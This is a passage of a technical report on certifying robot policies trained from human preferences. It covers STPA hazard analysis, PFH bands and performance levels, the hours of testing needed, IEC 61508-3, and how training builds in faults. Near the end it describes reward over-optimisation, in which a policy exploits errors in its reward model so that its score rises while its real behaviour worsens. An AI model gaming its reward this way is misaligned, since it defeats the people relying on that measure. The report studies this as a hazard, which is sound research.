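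The second step is a diagram of who or what controls what. At the bench, the worker instructs the policy, the policy commands the arm, and the cameras send back images. In the third step, the analysts take each command and look for ways in which it could cause a hazard. For the command to open the gripper, they might find:

- **Not given when needed:** The gripper holds on while the worker pulls, and drags the worker's hand along when the arm moves off.
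- **Given when it should not be:** The gripper opens when nobody is there to take the part.
- **Given too early or too late:** The gripper opens before the worker has a firm hold.
- **Stopped too soon or applied too long:** The gripper opens halfway, and the part slips through.

The fourth step is to work out why each of these could happen. For example, the policy might open the gripper early because a glove resting on the part looks like a hand holding it. That leads to a requirement that does not depend on the cameras, such as letting the gripper open only after a wrist sensor has measured a steady pull of 5 N for 0.3 seconds.

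The analysts number every item, so anyone can trace the requirement back to the early release, the hazard and the injury. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) describes how to translate unsafe commands into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. "Whenever the gripper opens, the worker is pulling" becomes a formula that a program can check against a recording, and the result could also serve as a training label.

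*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a robot that touches people by design, one that assists with breast imaging. According to Leveson and Thomas, STPA found everything that older methods found in comparisons, plus many more causes, at lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, so this assessment is not neutral. Finding more causes than older methods also doesn't mean that STPA finds all of them.

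### What raters notice and what they miss

Preference data can help find hazards, because people react to behaviour they could not have specified beforehand. For example, workers might keep rejecting clips in which the arm swings past someone's face, even though it never comes close enough to trigger a stop. If that hazard is not in the hazard table, their choices are a reason to add it. Comparisons also help rank behaviour that is hard to quantify, such as how clearly the arm's movement shows where it is going.

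Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study when training can pick up such unwritten rules. They assume that raters have different goals but agree on which situations are unsafe, and that each rater dislikes those situations far more than anything else. For a run of L steps, the penalty for an unsafe step must exceed 2L times the largest ordinary reward or penalty. With 20 steps and ordinary rewards between −1 and 1, the penalty must exceed 40. Every rater then prefers every safe run to every unsafe one, and a reward model trained on unlimited data ranks them the same way.

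In simulated tests, one group of raters supplied ten times as much data as the others. The reward model still scored safe runs above unsafe ones, but it also gave higher scores to runs that met that group's goals, such as a particular speed. Lin and Brown therefore learned a set of skills from the preferences and combined them for new tasks. This substantially lowered safety costs without an explicit safety signal.

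This is a good argument for collecting preferences, but it relies on the raters already agreeing about what is unsafe. If none of them realises that the bottle contains solvent, their shared set of unsafe actions will not include fetching it. The resulting network also outputs only scores, and an assessor cannot read off from them which situations the raters were avoiding.

Even when raters can see a danger, an ordinary comparison may not record it well enough. In their racing game, Kazantzidis and colleagues found that preferences without the separate safety judgements had no obvious effect on how often the car left the road. *GRAPE* (2024) trained a robot arm with preferences for completing its task, and the arm put a box into a pot but hit an obstacle on the way. When the preferences were for a safety objective instead, the arm avoided the obstacle. In both studies, somebody had to decide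 beforehand that the comparison should be about safety or a particular hazard.

Other hazards do not show up in a clip. A video of the bench robot looks the same whether a casting is at 20 °C or 200 °C, and a burr on the edge of a bracket may be too small to see. Raters who have only the video will rank these handovers by how smooth they look, so training could make a dangerous handover more likely.

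Raters also set the boundary between safe and unsafe in different places. Kazantzidis and colleagues gave the same 600 pairs of clips to two people. The two disagreed on only about 2% of the pairs that included an unsafe clip and that neither had skipped. But both had skipped 172 pairs, some because the clips were ambiguous. The second person treated most borderline positions at the edge of the road as safe, and the car trained on those answers drove closer to the edge. A hazard analysis would have set that boundary as a single distance for everyone. In a separate test, the researchers falsified answers about unsafe clips. The method was somewhat resistant to up to 10% wrong answers but broke down beyond 15%.

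### Labels that start from a hazard

A developer could avoid some of these problems by doing the hazard analysis first and deriving the labels from it. The closest published attempts mostly produce hand-written cost functions rather than human comparisons.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) derives a safety requirement from a hazard analysis for a simulated delivery vehicle. The analysis was a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which analysts use guide words to look for dangerous deviations. It found that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones could seriously endanger the goods, so the requirement was that the vehicle spend no more than 20 steps there. In training, the penalty was 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

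An assessor can trace the 0.1 back to the HAZOP, but the limit of 20 steps was dropped. The 21st step carries the same penalty as the 20th, and a collision carries the same penalty as 100 steps in a zone. The tests did not check the limit for each mission either. They compared it with the average time per mission, which was 15.9 steps, so many missions could have exceeded 20. The published formula also subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for colliding. The results suggest that the mistake is in the paper and not in the code, but an assessor would have to check.

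A separate verification team found a failure that the developers' own tests had missed. When the team started the vehicle close to the obstacle, the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, and the share of missions that reached the goal fell to 57.6%, below the required 60%. Imrie and colleagues assume that their initial safety requirements are correct, so their method does not check whether the HAZOP missed anything.

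Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, instead train first and analyse afterwards. They divided a simulated drone's mission into phases and used STPA's categories to look for unsafe actions in each. One constraint was to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. The drone reached its target in all 20 flights past a single tree in still air, but it broke this constraint, which a test of task success alone would have missed. In a wind of 9 m/s, only 55% of flights succeeded, mainly because the drone steered too weakly or too strongly.

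The researchers then used the analysis to change the drone's training signal, adding a penalty for coming too close, and gave it extra training in wind. They have not reported how the retrained drone performed. They also judged the original drone safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, which is hard to reconcile with its breaking the constraint in still air. They acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to find every way a loss could occur.

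For collisions, developers can derive preference labels from a measurement. In *NeurRAFT* (2026), a motion planner for robot arms generates its own pairs of movements and ranks them by their clearance from obstacles, without human raters. An assessor can trace each label to a distance and measure that distance again. This method doesn't cover choices unrelated to clearance, such as which end of a bracket the robot offers.

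Tayal and Nambi try to extend the list of dangers automatically. They found that a fixed set of scoring questions often misses rare failures. Their program looks for pairs of images in which the scores rank the unsafe image above the safe one, and a larger model then writes a new question that would have distinguished them. This can improve the coverage of failures that somebody has already recorded as unsafe, but it cannot find a hazard that has never produced such a record.

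*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) identifies hazards without needing a previous failure. For each command, a language model fills in a 12-cell table that pairs the task, the environment and the user with each of four hazard categories adapted from ISO 12100 and ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots. The model also lists missing information and whether it is critical. For "bring me the coolant", the missing information might be which of two bottles contains coolant. The system uses the results for checks before and during the task, not for training. A developer could turn them into training labels, but would then need evidence that the model fills in the table correctly.

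A more modest improvement would be to attach a hazard number to every comparison. Raters in the racing game already named the worst hazard in each pair, and raters at the bench could pick it from the hazard table. Developers could then count the comparisons for each hazard and see which hazards had none. Training could use the same numbers, since the general formula in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives each safety constraint its own cost function and limit.

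Numbered labels would document what went into training, but they would not show that a given behaviour came from a given label. In the racing game, the hazards affected one another. When Kazantzidis and colleagues gave less weight to collisions with other cars, the car also hit more potholes, because the collisions pushed it into them. Numbered labels also would not reveal a hazard missing from the table. An "other danger" option could let raters flag missing hazards that they can see. If several raters chose it for the same clip, the analysts would have a possible sixth hazard to describe, estimate and reduce.

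## Integrity levels and the amount of testing they imply

The bench robot's force-triggered stop has to reach performance level (PL) d. Each performance level corresponds to a range of PFH, the average frequency per hour of dangerous failures of a safety function. A failure is dangerous if it would leave a person unprotected, so a force sensor stuck at zero counts even if nobody's hand is under the gripper at the time. A sensor that stops the arm for no reason is a nuisance but doesn't count toward PFH.

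### The bands and the levels for robots

Performance levels and safety integrity levels both represent ranges of the hourly rate of dangerous failures, and IEC (2010) published guidance that relates the two scales. The machinery standards do not use SIL 4.

| Performance level | Safety integrity level | PFH band (dangerous failures per hour) | One dangerous failure at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
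| PL a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | every 1.1 years |
| PL b | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | every 11 years |
| PL c | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | every 38 years |
| PL d | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | every 114 years |
| PL e | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | every 1,140 years |

The limit applies to all the parts the function needs, taken together. If the force sensor contributes 2 × 10⁻⁷, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the brakes 3 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is within PL d. Any other part the function needed, such as a learned policy, would have to fit within the remaining 4 × 10⁻⁷.

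The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required safety functions to meet PL d with a Category 3 design. In Category 3, no single fault disables the function, usually because two channels do the same job. The 2025 edition relaxed the requirement for a second channel. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft of Part 1, lists two alternatives at SIL 2: hardware that tolerates one fault, or a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷.

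*The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article supplied by the chip maker Analog Devices and written by a member of the ISO committee, explains the odd figure. After years of debate, the committee chose a rate that a single channel with self-tests can reach only if its parts are very good. The writer had opposed mandatory redundancy, partly because modern semiconductors can be far more reliable than older mechanical parts.

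Part 1 puts an arm in Class I if it weighs no more than 10 kg, moves no faster than 250 mm/s and presses with no more than 50 N. All other industrial robots are in Class II. According to IBF Solutions, the safety functions of a Class I arm usually need only PL b. The class depends on what the arm can physically do, without counting limits imposed by its safety functions. The bench robot's arm can press with more than 100 N, so it is in Class II, and training the policy to move gently would not change that.

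The new edition also requires more functions. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20, up from only a few in the 2011 edition. Manufacturers already sell arms with many of them. Universal Robots offers several, including limits on joint position, joint speed, tool speed and tool force, and the testing company TÜV Rheinland has certified them to PL d, Category 3.

### What the number covers

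Engineers calculate a PFH from how the hardware channels are arranged, how long each part lasts on average before a dangerous failure, what share of those failures the self-tests catch, and how likely a single cause is to disable both channels.

The ELE Times article gives an example for a single channel with self-tests. To reach 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, its parts must average 62 years between dangerous failures, and the tests must catch 90% of those failures. One failure in 62 years is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the tests miss a tenth of that, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁷. The standard's figure of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ is higher mainly because its model also includes failures of the test circuit.

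None of these inputs describes what a program does. Software faults are systematic, so IEC 61508 sets no target failure rate for them and relies instead on stricter development methods at higher levels. A PFH of 10⁻⁷ for two processors that check each other therefore does not cover mistakes in the policy running on both. The committee member writing in ELE Times also considers systematic failures in complex technology a bigger concern than random hardware failures.

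It can still make sense to speak of a failure rate for software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), point out that a program is simply correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but that the world feeds it inputs partly by chance. If each input has a probability p of triggering a failure, and K inputs arrive per hour, then

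probability of at least one failure in t hours = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−pKt)

so the program fails at a rate of pK per hour. The bench robot makes 300 handovers in an eight-hour shift, so K is 37.5. If the policy has to keep clear of a hand at every handover, the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour allows one dangerous failure in 37.5 million handovers. (Whether other protections could reduce the number of occasions that count is a separate question, about how much credit the policy deserves.)

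In the earlier example of preference training, the ideal policy reached past the worker's hand once in 5,400 handovers. That is 0.007 times per hour, or about 7,000 times the PL d limit if each reach counts as a dangerous failure. The score gap between waiting and reaching was 4, and it would have to be about 12.8 to bring the rate down to the limit. Under the Bradley-Terry model, evaluators would then prefer the worse clip about once in 380,000 comparisons. Developers would need a very large number of comparisons of this one choice to confirm such a gap.

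### How many hours of testing would show the rate

A maker who cannot calculate a policy's failure rate could try to measure it. Suppose the robots run for T hours without a dangerous failure. If the true rate is λ per hour, the probability of such a clean run is e^(−λT). The 95% upper limit is the value of λ at which this probability falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3.0 / T

At any higher rate, a clean run this long would happen less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the 3.0 becomes 4.6. The hours needed for 95% confidence are:

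| Target | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots running without pause |
|---|---|---|
| PL b, below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 4 months |
| PL c, below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 1.1 years |
| PL d, below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| Single-channel option for robots, below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 million | 7.7 years |
| PL e, below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 34 years |

A large manufacturer could complete the PL b test, and perhaps the PL c test, before launching a product. The PL d test would take so long that many robot models would be outdated before it finished.

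The policy also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A policy that fails at a rate of exactly 10⁻⁶ per hour has a 5% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure. At half that rate the chance is 22%, and at a tenth of that rate it is 74%. If one failure occurs, the robots need 4.7 million hours in total to support the same claim.

These hours count only if they resemble the work the robot will do. The maker learns very little about the risk of crushed hands from three million hours in which nobody reaches under the gripper. Someone also has to notice every dangerous failure, including those where the worker happened to pull back in time.

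Retraining restarts the count of test hours, because the new weights are a different policy. With ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes show that a change affects only one function and keep the test results for the others. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so an update meant to improve handovers may also change how the arm moves around a corner. To keep the earlier hours, the maker would have to argue that the old and new policies are equivalent in their safety-relevant behaviour. Comparing their actions on recorded scenes would support that argument, but only for similar scenes.

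The comparisons used for training add very little to the total. A collection of 100,000 ten-second clips would be large for a robot, but it holds only 278 hours of behaviour. Even if no clip contained a dangerous failure, the upper limit on the dangerous failure rate would be about 0.011 per hour, roughly 11,000 times the PL d limit. The clips also usually come from earlier versions of the policy, so this upper limit would not apply to the finished robot.

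### Violation rates in SafeVLA-Bench

Measured violation rates for VLA models are much higher than any of these limits. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored 24 policies for safety on two existing simulated benchmarks: LIBERO, in which an arm moves objects on a tabletop, and RoboCasa-365, in which a mobile robot works in a kitchen. It left the tasks and starting positions unchanged and recorded what happened on the way to the goal.

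They applied up to eight kinds of limit to each episode. Three of them cap contact forces at 200 N. The others forbid the robot to:

- move an object it was not asked to handle by more than 5 mm
- tilt a held object by more than 15° while carrying it
- let a held object slip 2 cm
- exceed 87 N·m of torque in a joint
- hit itself

A limit does not apply when the task requires breaking it, as when the robot must tilt a bottle to put it into a wine rack. An episode is unsafe if the robot breaks any limit that applies.

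Fifteen of the 18 policies tested on LIBERO completed more than 90% of their tasks but still broke a limit in 18% to 28% of episodes. On RoboCasa-365, 38% to 56% of successful episodes were unsafe, depending on the policy. The most successful policy on that benchmark completed 81.9% of its tasks, but only 50.1% of its episodes were safe, which placed it sixth of nine for safety.

Fan and colleagues also used their safety labels to train a policy with DPO. They collected 1,600 runs of π0.5, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence, on one group of LIBERO tasks. From these they built 607 pairs in which both runs started from the same position and completed the task, but only one was safe. Training on the pairs raised the share of safe episodes from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. This is a good improvement for 607 pairs,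 and an assessor could trace every label to a measured limit.

The results also show why retraining restarts the count. The three training runs used the same pairs and differed only in their random starting numbers. The best run produced 94.5% safe episodes, so the other two must have averaged about 89%.

To compare these results with a performance level, suppose each episode lasts one minute, each unsafe episode contains one violation, and every violation is a dangerous failure. After DPO, 9.2% of episodes were unsafe, which is 5.5 violations per hour, or 5.5 million times the PL d limit. Even if only 1% of episodes were unsafe, the rate would be 0.6 per hour, or 600,000 times the limit. The reported durations of violations suggest that LIBERO episodes last closer to ten seconds than a minute, so the hourly rates would be several times higher.

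This comparison does not estimate how often a robot would injure someone. The simulated scenes contain no people, and most of π0.5's violations on those LIBERO tasks were nudges to another object. Fan and colleagues describe their thresholds as simulator stand-ins, not certification limits. Halving the force limit lowered the average share of safe LIBERO episodes from 78.1% to 60.9%, and relaxing all the main limits together raised it to 94.9%. Even with the relaxed limits, a robot would commit about three violations per hour under the same assumptions.

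A benchmark's mix of scenes also differs from a workplace's. In one kitchen task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, which suggests a problem with the task or the limit. The untrained π0.5 was safe in 85.0% of the test episodes for the DPO study but in 75.5% of the episodes for the same group of tasks in the main comparison. If both tests used the same weights, the choice of starting positions made more difference than the training did.

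Other benchmarks add hazards on purpose, so their violation rates depend on how many hazards the designers put in. To estimate the violation rate in operation from such a result, a maker would need to know how often each hazardous scene occurs at the real bench.

The DPO test also used only 200 episodes for each trained policy. Even if a policy had broken no limit in any of them, the 95% upper confidence bound would have been 1.5% of episodes, or 0.9 violations per hour assuming one-minute episodes. That rate is 900,000 times the PL d limit.

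### The case against testing as proof

Engineers knew about this problem long before VLA models existed. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered systems such as flight controls, which might need a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so even with 10,000 copies on test, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour and call rates from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ moderate. PL e is in the first range and PL d is in the second. Their paper therefore does not show that testing to PL d is infeasible, although a policy that changes every few months would change before the test was finished.

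Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to use reliability growth models, which estimate how reliable a program will become from how quickly it improves as engineers fix its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extending that trend, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight-control target. Finding the last one would take 340,000 years, because a bug that rarely causes a failure also rarely shows up in a test.

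A robot maker might draw a similar curve by collecting failures, turning them into preference pairs and retraining. The curve would be less trustworthy than one for ordinary software, because retraining can also make previously safe behaviour unsafe.

The second shortcut is to have several teams write separate versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given hour, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in a million hours. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two VLA models built on the same base model or trained on the same recordings would probably share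 even more faults. For example, if the recordings contained no grey gloves, both models might fail to recognize them.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two reliability researchers in London, also published a paper on these limits in 1993. They used Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior opinion about the failure rate and update it with the test results. In the simplest version, the assessor begins by treating all rates as equally plausible. After T hours without failure,

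probability of a further t hours without failure = T / (T + t)

After 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, the chance of another 3 million such hours is one half. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would run for 4 million hours in total. On this reasoning, a fleet that had just passed the PL d test would have a 43% chance of getting through its first year without a dangerous failure.

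Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as a good development process, could justify a more favourable prior opinion, but they doubted that anyone could justify one strong enough for the most demanding targets. Littlewood again concludes in a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels engineers can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest.

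### Ways to need fewer hours

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, however, Ashmore (2014), of the British government's defence laboratory, argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case. Where this is possible, he argues, a developer who merely follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. He accepts that quantification will not be practical everywhere and is therefore unlikely to become an explicit objective in standards.

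Littlewood and colleagues later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which asks less of the assessor's prior opinion. The assessor makes one limited statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁷", and the method assumes the least favourable distribution of rates consistent with it. Suppose the statement gives confidence θ in a rate of at most ε, and the target is a higher rate λ. After T hours without failure,

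confidence that the target is met ≥ θe^(−εT) / (θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−λT))

With θ at 0.9, ε at 10⁻⁷ and λ at 10⁻⁶, the maker needs about 830,000 clean hours for 95% confidence, which a hundred robots could complete in less than a year. With θ at 0.5, the maker needs 3.3 million hours, slightly more than the original calculation required with no prior opinion. The saving depends entirely on setting θ at 0.9, and for a learned policy that value would have to come from evidence about how developers made the policy. There is little experience of how often policies with a good development record have such low failure rates.

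A proven-in-use argument uses hours from normal operation. An annex to Part 7 of IEC 61508 describes this kind of statistical evidence for existing software and gives the same figures as above, 30 million failure-free hours for a rate below 10⁻⁷ at 95% confidence. The fleet of 1,000 robots would collect enough hours for PL d in nine months. During that time, a conventional safety function could protect the workers while the maker recorded every time the policy alone would have failed.

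This is the most plausible way for a VLA model to accumulate millions of hours, but the weights must stay fixed, the records must capture every dangerous failure, and the new workplace must present the same mix of situations as the old ones. The last condition is hard for the bench robot to meet because its tasks change. For example, hours spent handing over plastic housings at one factory do not show how the policy behaves with sharp brackets at another.

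Simulation can be faster than real time. At PL d, the maker needs about 112 million handovers without a dangerous failure. If one computer can simulate a handover in a second, 100 computers would finish in 13 days. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that accelerated tests can establish even very low failure rates for a system that receives inputs rarely and can process them quickly. They excluded from this real-time systems such as flight controls, which take in data many times a second and often use all the computing power available. A policy also processes many images during each handover, so simulating one may take longer than a second.

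The larger assumption is that the simulator reproduces the failures that matter, including those that depend on how gloves look under factory lights or how a startled worker's hand moves. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator calculates contact only once per step, which smooths out brief peaks in force. A peak lasting a few milliseconds may be enough to injure a finger.

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose grey gloves against a grey bench occur in one handover in 100,000. The maker simulates only that scene, 10,000 times, and the arm hits the hand in 30 of the runs. At 37.5 handovers an hour, the scene contributes 0.003 × 0.00001 × 37.5, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, to the hourly rate, which alone exceeds the PL d limit. Ordinary sampling would need about a billion simulated handovers to produce 10,000 such scenes.

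The estimate can be no more accurate than the figure for how often the scene occurs. If grey gloves appear in one handover in 10,000, the rate is ten times higher. The maker also has to know which scenes to simulate, because a scene missing from the list adds nothing to the estimate, however often it occurs at the bench.

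## Systematic failures and the record of how the policy was made

Testing can reveal a fault in a policy only if the tests trigger it. Conventional safety software has the same problem, so assessors also look at how the developers specified, wrote, checked and changed the program. Part 3 of IEC 61508 sets out what they should find. In IEC's draft of the next edition, Part 3 covers any software in a safety-related system and any software that helps to develop one. If the policy were the safety function, the software covered would include the program that trained it.

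### How IEC 61508-3 controls software

The developer starts by writing down what each safety function requires of the software. For the bench robot's force-triggered stop, requirement 12 might read: "If the force exceeds 100 N while the gripper is within 300 mm of the bench, command a stop within 10 ms." The other 90 ms of the stopping time are for the sensor, brakes and arm.

Traceability links this sentence to the other documents. Forward links lead from requirement 12 to the part of the design that carries it out, and from there to the tests. Backward links lead from the requirement to the crushed-fingers entry in the hazard table. An assessor can follow the links in both directions from any item, looking for requirements that have no test and for code that has no requirement and so may do something nobody asked for.

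Reviewers then inspect the design and the code. For each phase, the standard also has a table of techniques, each with a rating at each SIL: highly recommended, recommended, no recommendation, or not recommended. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique, or uses one that is not recommended, has to justify this to the assessor. For example, tests that run every statement at least once are recommended at SIL 1 and highly recommended from SIL 2. Tests that take every branch are highly recommended from SIL 3.

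Development tools also need evidence, and how much depends on the damage they could do. A text editor cannot put a fault into the finished program without the developer seeing it. A test tool can miss a fault but cannot create one. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, can introduce a fault that nobody sees, so it needs the most evidence.

After release, the developer has to control every change by working out which modules it affects, retesting them and, if the effects are wide enough, revalidating the whole system. Configuration management records which version of each file and tool went into the product.

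ISO and IEC reviewed these tables technique by technique in TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted unchanged. They found that many techniques work as usual for the libraries and machine code underneath a neural network, but that several are very difficult to apply to the model itself. One example is statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that tests execute. A typical network performs the same calculations on every image, so a single picture of an empty bench can execute almost every statement. The developer can therefore reach nearly 100% coverage without testing how the model handles gloves.

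### The table entry on artificial intelligence

The 2010 edition's table for software architecture lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended at SIL 2, 3 or 4. The bench robot's force-triggered stop needs PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2, so it matters whether the entry covers all uses of AI or only fault correction. In *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from about 2018, an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices took it as advice against any use of AI above SIL 1.

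*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) quotes the standard's own, narrower description of the technique from Part 7 of the series. It concerns AI that forecasts faults, corrects them, or supports maintenance and supervision. Braband, of Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of TÜV Rheinland, explain that such a system would become unpredictable because it would change in response to its own faults. They argue that AI in the control system itself is a feature, not a reaction to a fault. This reading is more convincing because the description defines what the entry covers, and a policy that moves an arm does not correct faults in the controller.

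The next entry in the table, dynamic reconfiguration, has the same rating. The 2020 paper *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* treats repeated learning as a form of dynamic reconfiguration and concludes that learned software cannot directly meet the standards. In TR 5469, ISO and IEC distinguish dynamic reconfiguration, in which a robot adjusts its own weights as it works, from regular updates that the maker manages through a process. This entry would therefore not apply to a policy with frozen weights either.

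Standards committees can name machine learning explicitly when they intend to cover it. The European standard for railway software, EN 50716, includes a table with an entry for "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" as a whole. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, the standard's working group now plans to clarify that the table is mainly about the design of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

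To pass an assessment, a policy that avoids both entries in IEC 61508-3 must still meet the requirements for specification, traceability, review and testing. These requirements are a much bigger obstacle than a single table entry.

Voting on the final text of the standard's third edition closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC still lists the edition as in development and has not announced a result. Until it is published, assessors have to work with the 2010 text. IEC's list of significant changes includes a new table of management requirements that brings traceability together, new requirements for development tools, requirements for regression testing, and an annex with guidance on data-driven systems. The entry on fault correction, which ISO and IEC described in TR 5469 as under review, is not on the list.

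The bigger change for AI is in Part 1 of the series. The scope in IEC's 2025 draft covers AI directly if developers can build and check it by existing methods. It covers AI that needs extra methods only when the standard is used with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It mentions AI with no known adequate methods only in a note that the hardware running it can still have a SIL. The computer in the bench robot could therefore meet SIL 2 even if the policy running on it could not.

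### What preference training can offer in reply

Developers who train on preferences already keep many records, or could do so at little cost. Some closely match the standard's requirements.

| What IEC 61508-3 asks for | Nearest counterpart in preference training | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A specification of each safety function | Written instructions to the raters, or cost rules | Partly. Instructions tell the raters what to look for, but the policy never receives them |
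| Traceability from hazard to code to test | A hazard number on every comparison, and tests for each hazard | Partly. The link runs from hazard to data and from hazard to test, with nothing in between |
| Review of the design and code | A second rater for a sample of clips, with agreement statistics | For the labels only. Nobody can review the weights line by line |
| Tests of each module | Tests of the reward model on comparisons kept out of training | Partly. They test the reward model, which does not control the arm |
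| Coverage of the program's structure | None | The program's structure does not correspond to the policy's behaviour |
| Evidence for tools that can introduce faults | Version records and tests for the training program, simulator and any model that acts as a rater | Weak. Correct training software can still produce a dangerous policy |
| Configuration management | Dataset versions, training settings, random seeds and a checksum of the frozen weights | Good |
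| Analysis of a change before release | None. Developers can only compare the old and new policies on recorded scenes afterwards | Poor |

The training record's good fit with configuration management is useful because, if a robot injures someone, investigators can establish exactly which weights it was running and which comparisons were used to train them. A company that cannot do this would fail an assessment regardless of any questions about neural networks.

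The most serious gap is in the specification. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data and the loss function take the place of a formal specification of behaviour. This leaves no individual statements to trace, because the information is implicit in the dataset as a whole. Preference data specifies behaviour even less directly, because a comparison records only that one movement was better than another, while a label on a photograph at least identifies a patch of pixels as a hand.

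Numbering the comparisons by hazard would show which comparisons address each hazard, but not which ones caused a given behavior. If the trained robot hands over a bracket with the cut edge first, the developer cannot find the faulty comparison the way a programmer finds a faulty line of code. Adding comparisons about sharp edges and retraining may also change how the robot handles heavy parts. ISO/IEC TR 5469 states that training data added to reduce one risk also affects the measures against other risks, so an assessor cannot verify each measure separately.

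The training program is more like a compiler than a text editor, because its output becomes part of the product. A developer can show that a compiler translates a known set of programs correctly, but training has no equivalent correct answer to check against. According to TR 5469, a certified tool already exists for the last step, which turns a finished model into a program for the robot's processor. Its certificate covers only this conversion, and a policy that reaches past a hand before conversion will still do so afterwards.

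*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* also found no standardised process for reducing high risks during learning and relearning. That was in 2020, and TR 5469 has since offered methods for parts of the problem. One is process FMEA, short for failure modes and effects analysis, in which analysts take each step of a process and ask how it could go wrong. For the bench robot's training, they might find:

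- **Recording the clips:** No clip contains a worker in grey gloves.
- **Showing them to raters:** The video is too small for the raters to see which end of a bracket is sharp.
- **Fitting the reward:** The reward model learns that slow movements are good, including slow movements towards a hand.
- **Adjusting the policy:** Training continues after the robot's measured clearance from hands has begun to fall.
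- **Releasing the weights:** Someone copies last month's file to the robots.

Each entry leads to a check that somebody can carry out and sign, such as a minimum number of clips for each type of glove. An assessor would recognise these checks as ordinary quality work, but they cannot show that the finished policy has no other faults.

### Three faults that training can build in

The faults below are systematic because every copy of the robot has them and replacing the hardware doesn't help. The measurements come mostly from language models, where researchers have studied preference training longest. Applying them to robots is an inference, though the training methods are closely related.

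**Raters disagree.** In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found that the people who labelled their training data agreed with each other on which answer was better about 73% of the time. If disagreement is equally likely on every pair of answers, each rater picked the less popular answer about 16% of the time.

In the earlier example, the bench robot reached past the worker's hand in 1% of handovers before training. If raters were this divided about whether that was worse than waiting, then with the same drift setting (β = 1) the ideal trained policy would still do it about once in 520 handovers. Raters agree more about obvious dangers. The 2% disagreement in the racing game would mean each rater was wrong about 1% of the time. At that rate the robot would reach past the hand once in 9,800 handovers, while the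 PL d limit allows one dangerous failure in 37.5 million.

Developers can collect several answers for each pair and take the majority, which removes most careless errors. Majority voting does not correct for unclear instructions. Suppose the instructions don't mention whether the arm may pass above a hand resting on the bench. If three out of five raters think it may, the majority vote labels the motion acceptable despite the disagreement, and every robot will learn a rule that no engineer approved. When agreement is low for one hazard, the developer should therefore review the instructions before anyone collects more data.

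**The policy exploits errors in the reward.** A reward model only estimates what raters want, so training against it for too long can make the behaviour worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the large one.

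The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, reached a peak and fell. One of their methods was to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the change in the large model's score closely followed

change in true score = d × (a − b × d)

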